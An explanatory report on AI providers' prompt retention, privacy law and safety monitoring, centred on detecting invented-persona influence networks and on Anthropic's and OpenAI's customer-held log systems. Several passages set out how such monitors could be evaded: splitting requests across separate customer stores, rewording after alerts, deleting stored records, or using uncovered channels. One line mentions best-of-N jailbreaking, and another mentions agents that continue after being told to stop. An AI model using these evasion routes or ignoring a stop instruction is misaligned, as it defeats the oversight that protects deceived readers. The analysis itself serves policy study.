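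Anthropic learned some of this from the platform's developers, who also used Claude outside the ZDR channel and referred to the researchers as customers. The investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed experiments on how chikungunya virus spreads and escapes the immune system. A platform whose users wrote as fake personas, such as retired ferry mechanics, would probably not have triggered such a block.

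## Why do customers and the law ask for less retention?

A hospital that summarises patient notes with a language model, or a law firm that drafts client letters with one, may want ZDR for reasons unrelated to political campaigns. But a provider can't know in advance which requests it will need in order to catch someone like the Westhaven consultant, so a log that covers the consultant usually covers the hospital and the law firm too.

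### What can happen to a stored prompt

People often send a model more than they should. For example, the engineer who thought the Kimi models were answering sent Anthropic working passwords from several Chinese firms. Anyone who steals a provider's log gets secrets like these. If the copywriting app has 5,000 users who each send 40 requests a month, a 30-day log holds about 200,000 requests, nearly all from people the provider never suspected.

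A court, the police or an intelligence agency can also demand a log, and a court may forbid the provider to tell the user. Encryption doesn't protect the log from such a demand if the provider holds the keys. Employees are a smaller risk, but a reviewer who opens the consultant's drafts to check on twelve residents may also find a letter to a divorce lawyer.

A provider can promise to search its logs only for abuse. But new owners, new managers or a new law could later change how the logs are used, and the customer would have no way to get the text back. Deleting the text protects the customer regardless of who runs the company in the future.

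### The New York Times preservation order

A copyright lawsuit showed that a court can make a company keep logs it would normally delete after 30 days. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, and in January 2025 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused at first, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI didn't commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

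According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of the API. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using ZDR, because the court had excluded Enterprise and OpenAI had never stored the ZDR customers' text. For example, a copywriting company on the default setting had agreed to a 30-day log, but OpenAI now had to keep its text indefinitely. OpenAI had no stored text to preserve from a rival company using ZDR.

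OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang answered such concerns at a hearing by saying the order was "not forever". The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). One could infer the same about the operators of persona networks, but this reasoning would justify keeping almost anything a user wanted to delete.

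The two sides then negotiated an end to the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, most of them apparently news sites.

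In October 2025, OpenAI said it still held data from April to September of that year. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. An investigator looking for fake residents of Westhaven presumably couldn't search it, so users bore the risks of longer storage without the public getting any extra protection from persona networks.

The publishers also wanted chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI later proposed to hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang required all 20 million, reasoning that unrelated chats could help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Cross-request detection similarly needs innocent text, because a monitor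 can tell that the consultant's requests are unusual only by comparing them with other people's.

Stein affirmed that decision in January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting the use of the evidence protected them sufficiently. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* doubts that anonymising chats keeps them private. That seems reasonable, because a conversation about a toll in one small port could identify its author without containing a name.

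According to News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a less redacted version in January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had kept deleting chats after the preservation order and had therefore replaced over a million chats in the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI denied violating the order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

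PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats, about one in 830,000. The publishers say the deletions and replacements skewed the sample. Whoever is right, lawyers obtained millions of conversations from people who had no part in the dispute.

### Political speech and people who need pseudonyms

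In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in an Ohio town. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had worked largely alone. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that Ohio could not punish this kind of anonymous leafleting. The ruling limits governments rather than companies, and McIntyre did not invent twelve neighbours with biographies. But she was one person campaigning against a local tax in the name of a group, which is uncomfortably close to what a detector would look for in Westhaven.

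Some people have stronger reasons to hide. Suppose five critics of a government that jails its opponents write under fifteen names, so that the police can't count them, and use a language model to disguise their styles. A provider comparing their requests would find the same demands written in many styles from one account. If it recorded this, the file would link fifteen pseudonyms to one payment card. The police might find that file more useful than the raw log, because the provider would already have connected the names.

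Dissidents can also deceive people. The Iranian exile group described earlier impersonated a real activist and profiled dozens of people in Iran, so a provider that exempted all opposition movements from its checks would have missed it. Telling that group apart from the five critics requires someone to read what both wrote and judge whom it might harm.

A private company would then be deciding which political campaigns look suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, attributed none of the ten operations in the earlier table to an American operator. Readers can't tell from the reports whether the companies found few American networks or look harder for foreign ones.

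### What the GDPR allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers almost any automated use of information about an identifiable person, including a scan that lasts a second. Zero data retention therefore leaves a provider with less to justify, but it doesn't exempt the provider's classifiers from the law.

If the copywriting company were Irish, two of the law's principles would apply to any log of its users' requests. Data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Storage limitation forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, though neither principle sets a number of days.

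The provider also needs a legal basis. It can hardly rely on consent, because an operator would refuse. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", covered in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024), a consultation draft from the board of European privacy regulators. The National Law Review lists three conditions for relying on this basis: the company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not override it.

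A search for the consultant would probably meet the first condition, because the people of Westhaven count as third parties and have an interest in knowing whether their supposed neighbours are real. Necessity is harder to show. If the provider could find the network about as well by a less intrusive method, it couldn't justify keeping a month of everyone's text. The balance of rights depends partly on what people reasonably expect, as JD Supra's *GDPR* notes. Users of an app that advertises zero retention don't expect a 30-day log, but users who have read a clear notice about the log have less reason to feel misled.

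The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as possible legitimate interests, so the law permits some monitoring. Neither purpose fits the toll campaign well, because the consultant isn't attacking anyone's network and nobody pays the ferry mechanic. The dating apps are much closer to ordinary fraud. Even for fraud, under the draft guidelines, a company should specify the type it wants to prevent and the data it needs, according to the National Law Review. On security, A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest* reports the board's warning that some measures involve large-scale, intrusive analysis of communications, which significantly affects the balance.

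CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, called the board's reading overly restrictive because fraud and cyber threats keep changing. The argument has some force here, since a provider that had to define persona networks in advance might miss new kinds.

The law also separates controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which act for them. For the consultant's drafts, the copywriting company would normally be the controller and the provider its processor. A processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. Those instructions can include checking for abuse. If the provider decided on its own to search the drafts for persona networks, it would become a controller for that search and need its own legal basis. It would also be breaking its contract if it had promised to keep no content.

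The GDPR gives extra protection to data about political opinions, health and religion. Article 9 prohibits processing that reveals them unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly, so it can also cover data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact.

The ferry mechanic is fictional and has no rights under Article 9, but a detector could find the mechanic only by also processing the drafts of real people who oppose the toll. Article 9 allows this processing with explicit consent, though a provider that doesn't know the end users can't easily ask for it. Another exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public", which a private draft isn't. A third allows processing for a substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law, so a legislature could authorise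 such searches and attach safeguards.

Without a law of that kind, a provider would struggle to defend sorting European users by political view. It could more easily defend searching for repeated biographies and wording without labelling anyone's politics. Even that search would process a lot of political text, so the provider would still have to justify it under Article 9.

These rules may loosen. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed on its position on amending the GDPR. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that a new Article 88bis would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest when they process personal data with AI. The Council also wants more safeguards on a proposed exception for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, according to the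 Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. An AI monitor that compared prompts might qualify under both provisions. The European Parliament, which must also agree, had not yet adopted a position.

noyb thinks the proposal would regularly put user IDs outside the GDPR. But Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the definition of personal data would stay the same, and a new article would explain that data can be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient that can't reasonably identify anyone. If so, the consultant's random safety identifier would still be personal data for a provider acting as the copywriting company's processor, even though the provider doesn't know the consultant's name.

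### Patients and legal clients

Some customers have professional duties on top of general privacy law. In the United States, a provider that handles identifiable patient information for a hospital must sign a contract limiting its use of that information under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. HIPAA doesn't require zero retention, and it does require security monitoring through records of activity in systems that hold patient data. But it generally limits hospitals to disclosing only what the task needs, and keeping a month of patient notes in an abuse log is hard to reconcile with that limit if the provider could do the same task without the log.

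American lawyers must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to clients' information. A firm would struggle to explain to a client why a software company's reviewer had read a draft settlement. Hospitals and law firms are also unlikely places to find a persona network, so logging their text would bring little benefit to justify the risk.

### Does any law require providers to look?

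The GDPR permits some monitoring but doesn't require providers to search for persona networks. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring this. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act's voluntary code of practice includes harmful manipulation among them. A provider could cite this to justify monitoring, but neither the Act nor the code specifically requires a search for persona networks.

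The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess how people might manipulate their services, including through fake accounts. That duty applies to the social media site where the ferry mechanic's post appears, not to a company that supplies the model behind a copywriting app. In the United States, federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but expressly doesn't require them to search for it. A duty to search for invented opponents of a harbour toll would therefore be surprising, and no federal statute seems to impose one.

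### People outside the contract

The people a persona network deceives have no say in a ZDR agreement. The dating apps' customers, for example, couldn't protect themselves by choosing a different retention setting, because they didn't know a model was involved.

The activist whom the Iranian exile group impersonated has privacy rights too. If the activist asked a provider that had kept no text what had happened, the provider could offer little beyond account records. Deleting the text would have protected the activist's copied posts from thieves, but it would also have removed evidence of the impersonation.

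These interests vary in strength. The dating customers lost money, and the people in Iran could have faced arrest if their profiles had reached the authorities. The Kenyan network had little reach, and a few posts about a toll may change nobody's mind. A provider has a better case for searching private text to stop fraud or impersonation than for searching it to find every small campaign with invented supporters.

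### Thirty days, a shorter window or none

A measure passes the proportionality test in EU law if it serves its purpose, no less intrusive measure would work as well, and its benefit justifies the intrusion. The table applies the invented odds from the earlier Bayes' rule example to the copywriting app and assumes the consultant's 76 requests are spread evenly over 30 days.

| Log | Requests a thief could take | Consultant's requests in the log | Probability of a persona network |
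|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 200,000 | 76 | 99% |
| 14 days | 93,000 | 35 | 6% |
| 7 days | 47,000 | 18 | 0.3% |
| None | 0 | Only the current one | 0.012% |

Shortening the log from 30 days to seven reduces what a thief could take by about three-quarters, but it removes nearly all the evidence against the consultant. The table overstates the longer log's advantage, because real requests aren't independent and the game studio would reach 99% too. The result also depends on the consultant's pace, since a seven-day log would hold every request if the consultant did all the work between Monday and Wednesday.

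Keeping logs longer helps when an investigation starts with a tip. If a social media company takes two weeks to expose the fake residents, the relevant prompts will be gone from a seven-day log, but at least some will still be in a 30-day log. The threat reports generally don't state how old the prompts were when investigators first needed them. If most were less than a week old, it would be hard to argue that 30 days of retention is necessary for this purpose.

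The tests of necessity and proportionality can still settle some cases. They count against logging a hospital's patient notes to look for persona networks, and against keeping everyone's text indefinitely. They also give a regulator reason to question zero retention for a public writing app that produces political posts, sends no user identifiers and never checks its users' drafts. The tests don't settle whether to keep an ordinary customer's text for seven days or 30 without better evidence. Even with that evidence, somebody would have to decide how much risk to the five critics is acceptable to protect the readers in Westhaven.

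Many providers already keep 30 days of text to detect other misuse, such as hacking. For them, the extra intrusion comes from searching that text for persona networks. They could limit it by comparing drafts automatically and letting staff read only the strongest matches. They could also keep a short log for everyone and extend it for particular accounts after a credible tip, much as the publishers and OpenAI replaced a blanket order with a list of domains. In Westhaven, that would work only if the tip arrived before the short log expired or while the consultant was still writing.

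## Can logs be kept for safety without the provider reading them?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a system in which software compares a customer's stored prompts but the provider's employees can't read them. In the main version of both designs, the text stays in storage that the customer controls, and the customer receives the alerts. This should work well for a bank whose API key has been stolen, but it would work badly for Westhaven if the company that receives the alerts is also the one inventing the residents.

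### From the 30-day rule to customer-held logs

The dispute began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first covered models and required 30 days of storage for both. The rule affected organisations that had ZDR, whether directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To use Fable 5, they had to turn on storage, but they could do so in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. Nothing changed for individual subscribers or companies on standard terms, because Anthropic already kept their text.

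Anthropic justified the rule with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. It also mentioned data extortion and government espionage. By default, no employee could open the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read text flagged by automated systems, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

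These limits did not satisfy many customers with ZDR. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that privacy obligations had kept banks, hospitals and law firms from adopting the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Metz cites Anthropic's admission that the policy would annoy customers used to zero retention and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow.

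OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. On 19 August it promised to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for finding misuse across several requests. But it accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning, saying in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that it needs some context over time to detect risks. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia described the disagreement as one about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep only the alert.

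The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was working on a similar system. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. More than 100 customers had helped to develop it, and Anthropic had consulted every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Text still had to be stored, but customers could now store it in their own cloud accounts.

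Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models. The offer was awkward because Anthropic argued in the same announcement that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it, as temporary ZDR does, was "not sufficient" against the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic may have thought these customers posed little risk. According to AWS, the arrangement runs until 31 December 2026 on Amazon Bedrock.

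### What was running by December

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Pogorelec reports that it works through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Other customers using Fable models are still subject to the ordinary 30-day rule unless they have temporary ZDR.

OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP in September and to publish a technical white paper at the same time. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) that the rollout began that month. OpenAI's documentation now lists "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as a setting and refers customers to a white paper and a setup guide. It doesn't include the number of customers who use the setting.

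PSP and Private Inference, the shielded processing described earlier, make up a package called Private Intelligence. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November and had not announced a price.

By early December, customers could use a version of both safety systems, but EFS had been public for less than two weeks. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared before the EFS beta, and at that time neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

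### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank has turned on EFS and one of its analysts asks Claude to summarise a contract. The usual live classifiers check the request, and Claude answers. The system then writes an encrypted safety record to the bank's cloud account. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), this record can contain the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The system promptly deletes its temporary copies.

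The bank holds the encryption keys, decides who may access the storage and keeps an audit log. But its employees can't read the safety records directly, because the records are in a protected format. To see what the analyst wrote, the bank probably needs its own ordinary copy of the conversation. Exame doesn't explain why the format is protected. One possible reason is that Anthropic doesn't want customers to collect the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use for training.

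Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored records for about 15 minutes. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs this software and the data stays within that company's environment. Metz reports that customers must still keep the text for 30 days, so a scan can compare today's request with one from three weeks ago.

If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that this contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can load the case into the software it uses for other security alerts. The team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

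Anthropic's September announcement said the flags would go directly to the customer but didn't mention that Anthropic would be notified too. In November, Metz reported that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't access the related data. Without the alert to Anthropic, a dishonest customer could ignore the flags.

EFS covers only requests made through the Messages API, Anthropic's main channel for sending text to Claude. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions with hosted agents. An operator who generated a thousand posts in a batch job could therefore avoid the scan, even though Anthropic would store the posts on its own servers for 29 days.

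### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's announcement describes a similar process in less detail. A customer using ZDR with PSP sets up storage that it controls, and automated systems compare related interactions there. Neither the announcement nor OpenAI's data-controls page specifies how long the customer must keep the text or whose machines run the comparison.

The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. Customers who think the decision is wrong can appeal by sending OpenAI whatever they consider relevant. This means an honest hospital doesn't have to reveal patient notes, but also that the accused customer chooses which evidence OpenAI sees.

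OpenAI can also impose Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), the variant described earlier in which it keeps a customer's text in encrypted logs that its staff normally can't read. In August, OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own infrastructure with keys that the customer controls. Its page on Private Retention doesn't make clear whether the customer gets those keys. If OpenAI holds them, the customer depends on OpenAI to enforce its own limits on staff access.

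Private Retention may also keep only some of a customer's requests. The documentation says that OpenAI may retain "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated safety review, but doesn't give the size of the sample. If it were one request in ten, OpenAI would keep about eight of the Westhaven consultant's 76 requests. With the invented numbers used earlier, eight requests would raise the probability of a persona network to only 0.04%, compared with 99% for all 76.

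A sample is more useful to software that compares names. If the consultant's requests are divided about evenly among the twelve residents, a random sample of eight requests has a better than 90% chance of including at least one resident more than once. A repeated name wouldn't prove anything, since novelists also reuse their characters, but it could justify having the software examine the account's later requests.

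| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Private Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls | On infrastructure OpenAI manages |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it is eligible and chooses to | The customer | Not specified | Not specified |
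| How long the text stays | 30 days, or longer if flagged | 30 days | Not specified | Probably up to 30 days |
| Who can review flagged text | Approved staff of the company storing it | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| What the model's developer learns | Flagged text, if the developer stores it | An alert without the text | Category and severity | Probably category and severity |

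The EFS column describes a customer that uses every EFS feature. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer could hold only the keys and leave its text stored with Anthropic.

### What the keys don't hide

Employees who can't read a log themselves may still run software that scans it. The software has to decrypt the text to compare it, wherever the customer stores it. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had explained how its software would decrypt and compare the text.

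OpenAI's existing key service for business customers shows one way to limit a provider's access to stored data. OpenAI stores each piece of data with an encrypted copy of its own data key, while the customer holds a master key that never enters OpenAI's systems. To read the data, OpenAI must ask the customer's key service to decrypt the data key. OpenAI hasn't said in its announcement that PSP works this way. If it does, the customer can record every key request and refuse any of them, but OpenAI's machines still handle readable text during a scan.

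Confidential computing is meant to reduce how much the customer has to trust those machines. It processes data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware isolated from the rest of the computer. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, the provider can't read the data inside even with full administrative control of the server.

The customer must also be able to check that the isolated hardware is genuine and running the right program. It does this through remote attestation, which Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes as a cryptographic proof that comes before any sensitive data is released. In a typical version, the chip calculates a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program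 it approved. The customer's key service releases the data key only if the two match. A program that someone has changed to also copy the prompts to an employee would have a different hash and would not receive the key.

A safety scanner could run inside such an environment and be limited to sending out a category, a severity and a list of transcript IDs. The customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever had inspected the scanner's code, but not every administrator at the provider. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues for using these techniques in safety checks in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

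Updates are a particular problem for detecting persona networks because operators change their methods, so the scanner must change too. Every new version has a new hash, so the customer must inspect it again, rely on someone else's inspection, or keep running an old version.

Attestation also can't show that an approved program is harmless. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system, argues that outsiders can't easily verify Google's private computing service because Google hasn't published its source code or the finished program. Yet publishing the scanner would let persona network operators test their drafts against it until nothing triggered an alert. A possible compromise is to let an independent auditor inspect the scanner in confidence and publish only its hash.

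*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses attested hardware for Private Inference, but the announcements of PSP and EFS mention neither confidential computing nor attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* studies both for running the company's models, but that doesn't establish that EFS uses them. A customer may therefore have a technical barrier against access by employees but only a promise about the scanner.

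Neither design settles what happens if a court demands the logs. In the New York Times case, OpenAI had no text from ZDR customers to preserve. With EFS or PSP, such text is stored, but on the customer's servers. Neither company had addressed whether a party suing the provider could obtain it.

### Whether the scans look for persona networks

Anthropic says EFS looks for signals of "serious misuse", including attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, but Anthropic doesn't mention influence operations. In its announcement, OpenAI describes people who repeatedly test its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as research, and AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop. A persona network might involve coordination across accounts, but OpenAI doesn't mention fake people or political campaigns.

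Both lists are only examples, and neither company has disclosed its exact criteria. The companies seem to have designed the systems mainly to detect cyberattacks. A scanner trained to detect the steps of an attack could process all of the consultant's drafts and flag none of them.

The 30-day rule did not apply to the influence operations in Anthropic's September report, because none of them used a covered model. Short posts, such as a sixty-word complaint about a harbour toll, don't require the most capable model available. An operator could use an older Claude model, for which an approved customer can still have ordinary ZDR without any comparison of requests. To cover such operators, Anthropic would have to extend EFS to cheaper models and explain to their users why its existing promise was no longer enough.

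The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so PSP would also have made no difference to any of OpenAI's cases that involved one.

Still, either company could add persona networks to what its scanner looks for. The cases below assume that it does and that the scanner recognises them reasonably well.

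### Stolen credentials at an honest company

Suppose a thief gets a bank's API key and uses it to write posts for the residents of Westhaven. EFS saves the drafts in the bank's storage, where the thief can't delete them because the stolen key gives access only to the model. When an alert arrives, the bank's security team sees that someone has used its account to write about a harbour toll in a town where the bank has no branch.

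The bank is better placed than Anthropic to investigate. It knows which of its servers should be using the key, and it can ask the employees responsible and cancel the key within minutes. An outside reviewer might reasonably have assumed that the posts belonged to one of the bank's marketing projects. Under ordinary ZDR, the bank might not have noticed anything until it received the bill.

Someone at the bank has to read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they now have to staff the alert queue. One monitor described earlier wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations in simulated traffic. At that rate, a company with 10,000 conversations a day would have to check about 150 false alarms daily. Large banks already employ people for such work, but a small software company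 may not.

The bank will also probably stop investigating once it has cancelled the key, since it has no particular reason to find the twelve accounts or warn the social media site. If the thief moves to a second company's key, Anthropic can't recognise the ferry mechanic there, because the first alert didn't contain the mechanic's name. The bank could include the names in its report, and Anthropic should ask for them.

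### One employee with twelve invented neighbours

A shipping company's employee might secretly use the company account to invent opponents of the toll. The company would have good reason to stop this, because it would get the blame if someone exposed the network. Anthropic found that large companies already monitor their staff for misconduct and were willing to do the same for AI agents.

To find the employee, the company has to link the flagged transcripts to a person. If it stores the request and user IDs that Anthropic suggests, it can probably trace the posts in a few minutes. If thousands of employees share one internal chat tool that records no names, the company may know only that one of them is posing as a ferry mechanic.

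The reviewer at the company also has context that the provider lacks. A game studio and a persona network may send nearly identical requests, which are very hard for the provider to tell apart, but someone at the studio knows whether it is making a game about a port town. Missing context accounts for much of the difficulty in detecting persona networks.

But the employer may be the wrong recipient for the alert. For example, five warehouse workers might use the company's account to draft real complaints about safety under fifteen pseudonyms. The scanner would find the same demands in several voices and report them to the company's security team. The employer might have a reason to punish the workers, while an Anthropic reviewer would have no obvious reason to. Keeping text away from the provider protects the company's privacy, but not always the privacy of the people who use its account.

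A manager might also have ordered the fake campaign. The company would then report it to Anthropic as approved marketing, and Anthropic would have no text to check the report against.

### When the customer is the operator

The French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites was a real company with clients. If an agency like it used EFS, the Safety Case would go to the people running the network. They would learn which transcripts the scanner had flagged. They could then vary the wording, divide the work among more accounts and see whether the alerts stopped.

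Anthropic would get its own alert, so the agency couldn't hide that the scanner had found something. But Anthropic couldn't read the transcripts, so it would depend on the agency's account of them. The agency could say it was writing sample posts for a training course. OpenAI would be in much the same position, with only a category and a severity to judge from.

The provider could ask every flagged customer for proof, but this works poorly when persona networks are rare. In the earlier invented example of a million accounts, a detector flags 10,000 lawful accounts that write in many voices and 100 that run persona networks. If 90% of the lawful customers can show convincing evidence of what they are doing and half of the operators can fake it, 1,000 lawful customers and 50 operators will fail the check. If the provider bans everyone who fails, it bans 20 lawful customers for each network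 it stops, and it misses the 50 networks whose operators faked their evidence.

Refusing to share text isn't strong evidence of guilt either. A law firm may have a duty to refuse, and the main attraction of these systems is that customers don't have to hand anything over. If a provider treated every refusal as proof of guilt, it would in effect bring back its own human review for anyone the scanner flagged.

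OpenAI can still escalate by imposing Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged requests from then on, and Anthropic can suspend a customer who breaks its usage policy. These measures help against an operator who carries on as before, but an operator who has just received an alert knows to be careful.

EFS keeps the earlier drafts, unlike ordinary ZDR, but in the operator's own storage. The operator also controls the keys and might delete the records or stop the scanner from opening them. The provider could detect missing or altered records if it kept a hash of each one, but the published descriptions of EFS don't include such a check. Without this or another safeguard against tampering, the design relies on a suspected operator to preserve the evidence.

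For now, both companies rely mostly on choosing which customers to trust. EFS is open only to eligible organisations, and OpenAI approves each ZDR customer. The customers that helped design EFS include large banks, Mastercard and Salesforce, which would lose a lot in a scandal. A small advertising agency may not qualify. But Anthropic wants to support products that serve eligible customers of their own, and the more widely it offers EFS, the less it can infer about a customer's conduct from their reputation.

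Someone who works for neither the provider nor the customer could review disputed cases instead. The customer could show this reviewer only the flagged transcripts, in confidence, and the provider would learn only whether the customer's explanation was true. The banks that helped design EFS discussed when a human could look at the text, so they are familiar with the idea of a limited exception. However, the reviewer would cost money, and someone would have to give them the power to demand the text from an unwilling customer.

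### One network in several customers' stores

The Westhaven consultant could avoid most of this by using four writing apps instead of one. Suppose each app has its own EFS storage and receives 19 of the 76 requests. The four companies would together store all the text, but nobody would compare it across companies. Under the earlier assumptions, each scanner would estimate the probability of a persona network at about 0.3% and raise no alert, while a scanner with access to all 76 requests would estimate it at 99%.

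Anthropic defended its 30-day rule by saying that it needed to correlate activity across time and accounts. EFS still allows comparison across time, and across accounts that belong to one customer and share one store. The announcement doesn't explain whether the software can combine findings from different customers' stores. If it can't, customers have gained control of their text, but the system has lost the comparison that would be most useful against an operator who spreads requests across accounts with separate stores.

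The original rule had part of this problem too, because Amazon and Google keep the logs for covered models on their own platforms. An operator with one account on each would have split the evidence between two places. EFS divides it further, into a separate store for each customer.

Alerts alone are unlikely to show that separate cases belong to the same network. If all four scanners sent Anthropic an alert with the category "influence operation", Anthropic would still not know whether the four cases concerned the same harbour toll. OpenAI's category and severity labels have the same limitation. To link the cases, each scanner would have to send something more specific, such as a fingerprint calculated from the recurring names and complaints, and customers might reasonably object that this revealed part of their text.

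Customer-held logs could be more useful when a tip arrives. Suppose the social media site sends Anthropic the names of the twelve residents after two weeks. The drafts would be gone under ordinary ZDR, but under EFS they would still be in the four stores. Anthropic could then, in principle, add the names to its scanner and search every customer's records without any employee reading them. The published descriptions don't mention such searches.

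Asking customers to search would be a poor substitute. Anthropic would have to send the names to all of them, including any customer that was running the network. Customers' staff also can't read the protected records directly, so each customer would have to search whatever other copies it had kept.

A search by the scanner could also be abused. Software that can search every company's records for the names of twelve fake residents can also search them for the fifteen pseudonyms of the five government critics. A government might demand that search and forbid the provider to tell its customers. Attestation could show customers that the program had changed, but only if the list of names counted as part of the program. Investigators would want to keep that list secret from the operator.

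## Can patterns be counted without storing the prompts?

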